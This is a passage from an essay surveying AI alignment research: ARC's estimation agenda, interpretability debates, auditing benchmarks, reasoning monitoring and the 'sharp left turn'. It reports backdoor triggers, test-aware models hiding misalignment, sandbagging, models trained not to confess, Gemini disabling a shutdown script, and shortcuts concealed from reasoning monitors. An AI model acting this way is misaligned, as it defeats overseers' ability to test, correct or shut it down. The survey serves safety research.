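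The slow detector still depends on a model staying trustworthy through a very long chain of reasoning, and a model that is trustworthy when it answers quickly may not stay so. Matolcsi also knew of no method for tracing the detector's verdict back to the parts of the stronger model that mattered. He concluded that the assumption had not made capacity allocation much easier.

### Obstacles for each tool

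Low probability estimation depends on how often different properties of an input occur together. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about eight times in a trillion. If unkind prompts also tend to be untrue, the real figure could be far higher, and the model may contain no information about that correlation. ARC answered that the estimate need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi accepted this as a reasonable standard for some purposes, but after a year at ARC he still couldn't say exactly what it meant.

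A deceptive model could also misbehave only when given a signal that no test would include. In an example from Christiano, the model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Any distribution that developers could write down would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would then be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated version of the method.

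Anomaly detection has trouble distinguishing harmful anomalies from harmless ones. If a robber attacks the vault with tiny robots and the AI defends it with tiny robots too, the diamond stays put for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data, so the detector might raise a false alarm. It might also miss a real betrayal, because seeking power could explain both an AI's good behavior in training and its bad behavior afterwards.

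ARC's proposed remedy relied on the fact that half-finished tampering is usually visible. If an AI plans to fake two cameras and developers remove half of its plan, one camera will show the diamond and the other won't. If they remove half of an honest plan, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi liked the idea but raised a case that ARC had no answer to. A robber might tamper with the cameras too, so an honest AI would defend both of them, and removing half of its plan would again make the cameras disagree.

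Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested existing detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They found that detectors worked well on some tasks but that none was effective across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful where little is at stake.

Each of these objections applies to only one tool, so ARC could work around either set by relying on the other tool. But empirical regularities and capacity allocation are problems for the explanations that both tools use. One ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that a formal theory of explanations would be valuable even if neither tool worked. After further argument, the researcher agreed that no realistic use of such a theory in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, because real models learn from real data.

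### How capacity allocation disappeared

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in the comments with a different plan. ARC had been willing to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as how much a queen is worth in chess. It now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a certain opponent, an explanation should let ARC predict that figure more accurately than it could by playing out a set of games.

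ARC now wants a single explanation, π, of everything the network has learned, instead of a separate explanation for each important behaviour. π would be built up during training and have roughly as many parameters as the network. An estimator would then use π to answer questions about the network, and would become more accurate with more computing time.

This removes the need to choose which behaviours to explain. The estimator handles any detail with no structure behind it. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten affect the output. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the combinations of those ten bits. The explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can then check the 1,024 remaining combinations itself.

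ARC judges success by what it calls the *matching sampling principle*. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. According to the principle, every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well in about the same time, and the explanation's size is at most proportional to the network's. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires it to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

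The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC hasn't defined exactly. Roughly, it can't assume that the network behaves the same way on unchecked inputs as on checked ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator needs a reason based on the network's structure before it can draw any conclusion about the other inputs. ARC wants this restriction because a deceptive model may behave perfectly on every input that anyone checks.

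ARC still has to learn from data that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it now has a way to distinguish this fact from "the model always behaves nicely". The fact about "Obama" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a network, while the claim about the model's behavior is about as complicated as the network itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept that claim without explanation. The researcher admitted that a form of capacity allocation remains, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. ARC aims to learn roughly the ones the AI has learned.

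### Where the difficulty went

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC's Michael Winer, lists four ingredients that the new route needs together: estimators that work for many kinds of network, tools that turn structure found during training into advice for the estimators, a way to handle real data, and a mathematical standard of good behaviour. Anomaly detection is now optional.

| Subproblem | Route that Matolcsi criticised | Route in 2026 |
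|---|---|---|
| Choosing which behaviours to explain | Required | Not required, though ARC must choose which facts about the data to learn |
| Explaining everything a network has learned | Not required | Required |
| Handling real data | Required | Required, but postponed |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | One of two main tools | Optional |
| A standard of good behaviour | Often assumed, as a catastrophe detector | Required, but little studied |

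Nobody has solved capacity allocation, which the earlier route required because ARC expected to be able to explain only part of a network. On the new route, ARC avoids the problem by assuming that a full explanation is feasible. If that is false, ARC will again have to choose what to explain, and Matolcsi's objection will apply again. The researcher who replied to him acknowledged that the changes make the agenda "look a lot more ambitious" and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

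The change may still be an improvement, because anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling, while it was hard to say what would count as solving capacity allocation. The other parts of the approach are less advanced. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, and he considers the standard of good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda. He wants an AI that helps users according to their present preferences and leaves hard questions to their future selves, without influencing them to approve of whatever it does.

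In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. He gives this less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

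### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that haven't been trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a fixed function to each result. The paper estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

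Their method describes the signals in each layer by *cumulants*. The first two kinds are the means and the covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The inputs follow a bell curve, so the higher cumulants all start at zero. The algorithm calculates how the first layer changes the cumulants, approximating the layer's fixed function with a polynomial, and repeats this for each later layer. The first cumulant after the last layer is the average output. Tracking more kinds of cumulant makes the answer more accurate but takes longer.

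For a network with *n* units in each layer and a target mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time on the order of *n*²/ε². The best new algorithm takes

*n*/ε²,

which is *n* times faster, apart from constant factors. Wu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions, and an ε² no larger than the order of 1/*n*².

They also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a common non-polynomial activation function. In some cases the algorithm matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But it often took longer to run, because nobody had optimised it for the hardware. It also works less well than sampling on deep networks.

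The advantage is greatest for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method can sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as sampling a million inputs. This is more encouraging than ARC's earlier experiments on language models, but the networks are much simpler, and the paper compares the method with random sampling, not red-teaming.

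Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This didn't work better than ordinary training, but it showed that developers can train a network on an estimate instead of samples. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators of the same kind.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation each time training changes the network. This step is much harder, because training can make the higher cumulants important, and the current algorithm ignores most of them. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on very wide networks with two layers of weights, only one of which is trained.

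Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

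## Is full interpretability required?

ARC's current plan requires a form of full interpretability because it depends on explaining everything a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and work out what each part does, have long disagreed about whether other approaches require it too.

Three claims are easy to confuse in this dispute. The first is that full interpretability, meaning a complete account of the network, would be enough to make AI safe. The second is that every route to safety requires full interpretability. The third is that every route requires at least partial interpretability. People often defend the second claim with evidence that supports only the third.

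### Would a complete account be enough?

If a complete account of a model showed developers that it was planning to seize power, they would know not to trust it but would still lack a model they could trust. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published an essay on what interpretability can achieve. One commenter compared the field to neuroscience, saying that even perfect knowledge of a depressed person's brain would not tell a psychologist how to help. Another commenter, who works on safeguards for untrusted AI, pointed out that developers may want to keep using a model they know to be scheming. Interpretability does not obviously help them do that safely.

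Developers also need a standard for judging the account. A model might sincerely believe that people would be better off under its rule, in which case a search for hostile intentions would find nothing.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could make it safe by running only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Nanda replied that today's tools can carry over more than researchers realise, for example in the exact strength of each internal signal. He also worried that thousands of harmless-looking rules of thumb might combine into something harmful.

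Nanda's first objection would not apply to a complete account of a model, so rebuilding the model from that account might work. But the plan would also need a standard of good behaviour and a method of rebuilding, and interpretability would supply only the account. Developers would also have to keep the account up to date if the model went on learning after its release. Nanda thinks this would be manageable, because he expects an account to become outdated only after substantial further training.

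### Two models that pass the same tests

The main argument for looking inside a network is that tests may not distinguish an aligned model from a power-seeking one that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. If the power-seeking model is good enough at recognising tests, both models give the same answers on all of them, so developers have to look inside the models to find the difference.

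Two models that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe. The argument therefore depends on the difference between the inputs developers can test and the inputs a model will receive in use.

Anthropic ran into a mild version of the problem in 2025, when the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model was running. Researchers call this technique *steering* and the direction a *steering vector*. With its awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

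The audit shows that behavioural tests can stop working and that a tool that works on a network's internals can help repair them. When Nanda's team discussed the case in December 2025, they could not think of another method they expected to do better. More realistic tests are the obvious alternative, but the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them. The figure of 8 per cent is less certain. The steering vector may have included some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused part of the measured result. Nanda's team doubted this but thought researchers should check for it.

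Lindsey's team needed only one direction for one concept and was far from having a complete account of Sonnet 4.5. The audit therefore supports the third claim and, if anything, counts against the second.

The two-model argument supports full interpretability only when combined with a point about the difficulty of proving that something is absent. Researchers can show that a model is deceptive by finding one instance of deception, but to show that it isn't, they have to rule out deception everywhere in the network. Nanda asks whether this would require understanding 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. Some doubt remains as long as the unexplained part is large enough to contain a deceptive plan.

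Full interpretability looks necessary if developers want to be nearly certain, from examining a finished model, that it is not deceptive. This requirement concerns one of Carlsmith's six components of a safety goal, the developers' confidence that they have succeeded. Developers who can accept more doubt don't need to understand the model as fully. A training method known never to produce deception could also make them nearly certain, but nobody has one.

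### Gao's case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal of complete understanding in late 2025. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each experiment yields a few bits of information, which together can form a misleading picture. A programmer who opens a proper debugger may see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects complete understanding to help most with questions that can't be answered from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming.

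His other reason concerns AI systems unlike today's. Developers who know why an alignment method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will still work on a new kind of system. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who repairs a program by changing settings until it works and has no idea when it will break again. Gao adds that many of the less ambitious methods will certainly fail at some point. Complete understanding would be required if all the less ambitious methods failed and nothing else replaced them, but he doesn't argue that it is required.

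Gao can point to progress since 2022, when researchers traced how a language model handles a simple grammatical task. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the units that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation didn't cover the network's other main type of layer. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check an explanation, they replace each part of the model outside it with that part's average value and see whether the model can still do the task.

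The comparison gives the newer method an advantage, because Gao's team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding. Gao hopes to eventually build a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and to use what he learns to understand something like GPT-2. He accepts that complete understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

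### Could anybody hold so much detail?

A commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about an AI without handing the work to another system, nobody could achieve it. A capable AI has absorbed far more detail about the world than a human mind can hold.

The person could instead take as long as they like over each question and look up only the relevant parts of the network. They would still have to show that nothing elsewhere changes the answer, which requires knowing about the whole network. The commenter then considered a weaker version, in which the person needs only good evidence that nothing elsewhere matters. Even this is difficult, because other components often compensate when researchers disable one, and some components push against the correct answer. The commenter also thought that anyone who settled for this weaker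 version was doing much the same thing as the researchers who favour partial methods.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a related argument about size in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation people want might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. A summary also has to leave out rare cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study AI as meteorologists study the weather, starting with large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules.

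These objections are strong against an account that one person can understand, but weaker against the kind ARC wants, which may be as large as the network and only needs to be readable by computers. Nobody can keep every line of an operating system in mind, but engineers can look up any part of it and use other programs to check the whole. Whether anyone can find such an account for a large neural network is a separate question.

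### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In his 2025 essay he rejected that view, arguing that its supporters hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

One difficulty is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron therefore takes part in many unrelated computations, and the tools that separate them always leave some error. The commenter who works on untrusted AI said that no published explanation accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the small part of the network it described. Another reader mentioned a deception detector that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if such detectors could give more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of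 models. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Nanda doesn't think behavioural methods will reach this level instead. He expects that no current approach will reach it for superintelligence, although he declines to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover. He would combine many imperfect checks, including some on a model's internals, so that a deceptive AI would have to get past them all.

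His argument doesn't refute the second claim, because a subproblem can be hopelessly difficult and still be required. If near-certainty about a superintelligence requires a complete account and nobody can produce one, then near-certainty is unattainable. Nanda avoids this conclusion by aiming only to improve the odds of catching misalignment, especially in the powerful systems that come before superintelligence. Partial tools can help with that even if nobody understands the whole network.

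### What happened to sparse autoencoders

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering, partly because of its experience with *sparse autoencoders*. It would now choose tasks with measurable results, such as extracting a secret from a model, and try the simplest methods first.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can recognise. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on the technique. They later decided they had learned too little, because they had mostly measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, and nobody knew how accurate the reproduction had to be for any practical purpose.

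Nanda's team also compared sparse autoencoders with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal signals, with the weights fitted to labelled examples, used to detect something such as a user's intent to harm. The team predicted that probes built from a few of the autoencoders' readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than probes built from the raw signals, but this was largely false. AI Frontiers reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They also did no better than ordinary steering vectors at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Nguyen and colleagues found them better at detecting personal information, but not when all the data was in English.

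Nanda's team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for should collect labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are better for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that a model has internal signals for whether it knows facts about the person or thing in a question. Finding the unexpected could matter a great deal for safety, since a deceptive AI might have a goal that nobody has imagined. However, larger autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones missed, so an auditor can't assume that whatever an autoencoder leaves unexplained is harmless noise.

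Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the whole field more harshly, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers filled layers of the network with random values, so they can't have shown what the network had learned. Another example is a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers switched to a different data set. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

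Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote this before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a clear example of a useful result. They prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, much as Lindsey's team did. They reject the second claim but still want to work with the network's internals.

### Finding faults that researchers have hidden

Researchers can measure how much these tools help by running an *auditing game*, in which they hide a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of the four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. Nanda's team admired the work but noted that the investigators had a data set in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search.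 Auditors had a harder time in a game about models that deliberately underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the auditors classified one model in five correctly, and then two in five with more access.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

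| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many prompts that make the model write the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many prompts that dictate the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in unusual formats, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant. None of them looks inside the model. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. Steering towards honesty made the results worse because models often claimed faults they didn't have.

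Tools for examining internals helped with some models and not with others. On the easiest group to audit, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the models with the most effective training against confession, the investigator did nearly four percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but made a difference in particular cases. The investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that only changed the prompts.

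This was partly because the investigator couldn't always use good evidence. For example, one model wrote programs that worked only on the test cases it had seen. The sparse autoencoder found directly relevant features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might therefore learn more from the same tools.

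### When does looking inside add anything?

An interpretability tool may seem to reveal a model's secret when asking the model would have worked just as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to test what such tools add beyond asking. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, a model is given ten facts about a situation and decides whether to defy its overseers, but only a few of the facts affect its decision. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and some learned no explanation.

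An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any tool can improve the best possible predictions. The gain in accuracy is at most

√(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information the tool gives about the model's next decision beyond what the agent could already learn from the ten examples and the model's own explanation. (They measure *I* in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.) If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already tells the agent everything the tool would, *I* is zero and the tool adds nothing.

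The experiments were consistent with this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as every internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which measure how much a small change in an input would change the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows a computation from one internal feature to another, gave no reliable benefit. Their results mostly reflected what the ten facts were rather than which ones the model was using.

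The models in these benchmarks may distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the original training had damaged them. Their chat quality had fallen to about 86 per cent of the base model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from its reasoning. They retrained the models with the same hidden rules by a gentler method. The *logit lens*, a tool that shows a network's provisional word predictions partway through its computation, then improved most on the models that had recovered most, so the damage may explain some of its poor results.

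Benchmarks can also overstate how well these tools work. Training a model narrowly on one fault can leave obvious traces in its internal activity, while the traces of a fault that arose in ordinary training might be much more diffuse. None of these models was a capable schemer trying to defeat its auditors. Outside methods may lose their lead against a model that hides its secret in every format, but such a model's internal activity might also be harder to interpret.

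### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers may be able to learn why a model acts as it does just by reading that reasoning. They would not need interpretability for this wherever the reasoning is complete and honest.

Nanda's team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to investigate why it sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and its instructions said that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing the problems or complying with the shutdown took priority. Once the instructions said that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. The team did not need tools that look inside the network to find this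 explanation.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do a task without it. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) describes work by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that reasoning is more faithful under these conditions. If a model can only work out the important steps of a hard problem in writing, a reader can follow them, but an easy act of deception might need no written steps.

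Developers can also spoil this evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Someone relying on the reasoning would have missed these shortcuts.

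According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. A reader who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

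Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Future models may not reason in words at all. The commenter who works on untrusted AI thought it reasonably likely that the systems that developers would want to control will reason in internal signals people can't observe, though one reply suggested that such signals would still be somewhat interpretable. Developers would have to interpret these signals or do without the model's reasoning as a source of evidence.

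Reading a model's written reasoning can therefore substitute for full interpretability in some of today's systems. This depends on developers not penalizing the reasoning during training, and on models needing to think in words and not disguising what they write. None of these conditions is safe to assume under the worst-case standard.

### A verdict on each claim

Full interpretability would help a lot in detecting a dangerous model, and developers might be able to use a complete account of how that model works to build a safe one. But it is not sufficient for alignment, because developers would still have to know what they wanted the new model to do.

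The second claim, that every route requires a complete account, lacks a reversal. Nobody has shown how to turn any safe AI into an explanation of how it works, and an AI could have good motives while being as hard to interpret as today's models. A safe superintelligence might be able to write the explanation itself, but only after the goal had been reached. The claim is most plausible for an AI that people could hand unlimited power, because they would want near-certainty about its motives and could not correct a mistake. It is probably false for an AI that helps with research under supervision, because people can check much of that work directly and tolerate some errors.

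The evidence that partial interpretability is necessary is better, but it also doesn't show that every route requires it. If a plan depends on testing a model's motives, there is a strong case for looking inside the model once it can recognise the tests. This may not be necessary for plans that rely on secure controls, because researchers who design such controls often assume that they can't tell what the AI is thinking, and try to make sure that it can't do serious damage whatever its motives are. But if an AI could defeat those controls, kept its aims out of its written reasoning and passed every behavioural test, its developers would have few ways to discover those aims except by looking inside the network.

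## Do all agendas share one problem that must be solved?

The strongest claim of necessity is that all agendas face the same hard problem, and that any agenda that leaves it out will fail whatever else it achieves. Some researchers believe this, but they disagree about which problem it is. The main candidates are keeping an AI aligned as its abilities grow, understanding abstraction, building a theory of agency, and answering certain philosophical questions.

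### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that almost nobody was working on the hard part of alignment. He didn't think the problem was extraordinarily difficult. He compared it to mastering any other scientific field, and said he was pessimistic because people were neglecting it. His argument has four premises:

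1. Some AI will eventually become good at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and good enough to threaten the whole world.
2. Accurate thinking has the same simple logical structure in every domain, so many kinds of training push a system towards it.
3. Nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards the ones its designers want.
4. Shutdown and other restraints get in the way of almost any goal, so a more capable system has reasons to throw off the restraints it learned in training.

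Soares concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. He calls the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn" and says "every viable alignment plan will probably need to grapple with" it.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes ate and had sex because they enjoyed it. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

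Soares also imagines a company that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The company decides alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable and starts trying to avoid shutdown. On this view, good behaviour before the turn is little evidence about behaviour after it. Soares admits this is inconvenient, because sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, though he couldn't specify those levels in advance.

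### Two plans he criticised

In a follow-up post, Soares went through about a dozen research plans, mostly in imaginary conversations with the people behind them. One reader objected that he should have quoted what they had actually written. Several of the people whose plans he discussed replied in the comments.

One paper proposed training AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares asked why truthfulness should survive the turn any better than other traits. He thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would keep making diamonds after the turn, and that truth was a harder target because it involves what the operators believe and what counts as manipulating them. The paper's appendix on alignment had said that researchers working on truthfulness would meet many of the usual difficulties, and its main author largely agreed with Soares. The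 paper was partly about whether truthfulness would be a good standard for governing AI.

Soares's comparison with diamonds is an informal reversal. He argues that anyone who could reliably aim an AI at the truth could also aim one at diamonds. Another commenter pointed out that this might not hold, because a successful method might depend on the details of learning human values and could then be little help with simpler goals.

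Soares also criticised the plan in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to train a reporter that reveals what an AI knows. He thought the AI might gain its new abilities outside training, as humanity gained most of its technology through culture rather than genes. Developers might then discover bad behaviour and have no quick way to train it out. The AI's concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to follow. He compared this to scientists scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution and learning to decode the visual cortex, only for one species to suddenly start thinking about topology. A reporter that could keep up would have to be so capable that developers would need to worry about its honesty too.

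Christiano replied that ARC had already considered several ways for an AI to gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for good strategies or reasoning about how to think better. He saw real problems here, but none that looked fatal. He argued that an AI that had been aligned so far would want to stay aligned, and would treat a risky new way of thinking as a problem to solve, as people would. He also asked what the AI would be computing after the turn, and why that computation would keep matching reality in new situations when the reporter's answers did not. Without such details, he found the argument too vague to help. Another ARC researcher added that ELK was meant as an ingredient of outer alignment, while the turn seemed to be mostly a problem of inner alignment.

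A commenter suggested that a language model with fixed parameters could keep notes, test its ideas against data, and write itself better prompts. The whole system might then become far more capable without further training, and a reporter trained on the original model could fall behind. Soares's argument also requires that the system's goals go wrong, which this example doesn't show.

### Can developers avoid the turn?

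Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that his plans would not help much with a sharp left turn, which he had ignored because he thought it unlikely. He understood Soares to mean that advanced abilities have roughly one natural structure, and that nearly any general AI will end up with it. The claim that every agenda must solve this problem depends on that premise. If capable minds can have several structures and the dangerous one is only the default, developers might be able to steer training towards another. Shah found it plausible that stronger oversight of both a system's results and its reasoning would do this. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 per cent.

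The evolutionary evidence is also open to dispute. Our ancestors told stories, made friends and enjoyed food, and we still do. Their behaviour carried over to the modern world fairly well, even though they never adopted natural selection's "objective" as their own. One commenter noted that developers can choose the situations an AI trains on. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee the problem, but he doesn't think current proposals take enough advantage of this.

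It is easy to name a subproblem that any solution to alignment must solve, but doing so proves little. Anyone who has built an aligned superintelligence has, by definition, built a system that is still aligned after gaining its abilities, but this only restates the goal. They may never have needed a method for keeping a system aligned through a sudden jump in abilities, because the system could have improved gradually while people corrected it.

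When the goal is to build an AI that helps with alignment research, the turn matters only if it comes before the AI is useful. Some people who share Soares's view believe it will, because they expect any AI capable of real help to already be dangerous. Carlsmith expects useful research ability to come first.

### Looking for problems that recur

John Wentworth's work on abstraction, which led to the theory of natural latents, was one of the few agendas that Soares credited with attacking the hard part. Wentworth expects surprises in such a young field, so he chooses subproblems by considering many plans and working on whatever blocks most of them. He calls such an obstacle a *robust bottleneck*.

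In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gives the example of someone trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. They couldn't have known which design would work, but quick prototypes and ways to visualise the electric fields in a material would have helped with many designs. He expects a problem that blocks many known plans to block unknown plans too. His *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* adds that this is more likely if the problem persists under different assumptions.

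Wentworth used similar reasoning against a researcher who had listed five questions that alignment probably had to answer, including what design advanced AI would have and when it would arrive. Wentworth thought none of them had to be answered. If a theory could cover all strong optimisers, as thermodynamics covers all heat engines, nobody would need to know the design in advance. The researcher replied that people can't prevent AI from doing bad things without thinking about AI, the bad things, and how to prevent them. That is true, but it makes the questions so broad that they restate the goal.

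In the same exchange, Wentworth remarked that finding a required question, or noticing that a question may not be required, is much easier than making a complete plan. He is clearly right about the second, since one plausible way around a question is enough to raise doubt that it is required. He can also be right about the first if someone finds a reversal, as cryptographers did for secure signatures. But Wentworth's own procedure is to look for questions that are crucial to many different approaches, then try to invent approaches that avoid them. If nobody succeeds, that shows only that every known approach requires answering the question.

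### The case for abstraction

Understanding abstraction, for Wentworth, means knowing which structures in the world different minds will use as concepts, and how those minds represent them. He argues that very different approaches get stuck on this:

- Interpretability researchers decide in advance that neurons, or directions in a network's activity, are the units that represent concepts. The network may use different units, and researchers need a way to discover them.
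- Theorists of agency want to define something that copies itself, such as a bacterium, inside a simulation of physics. Most of the difficulty is in saying what counts as a copy when no two bacteria match atom for atom.
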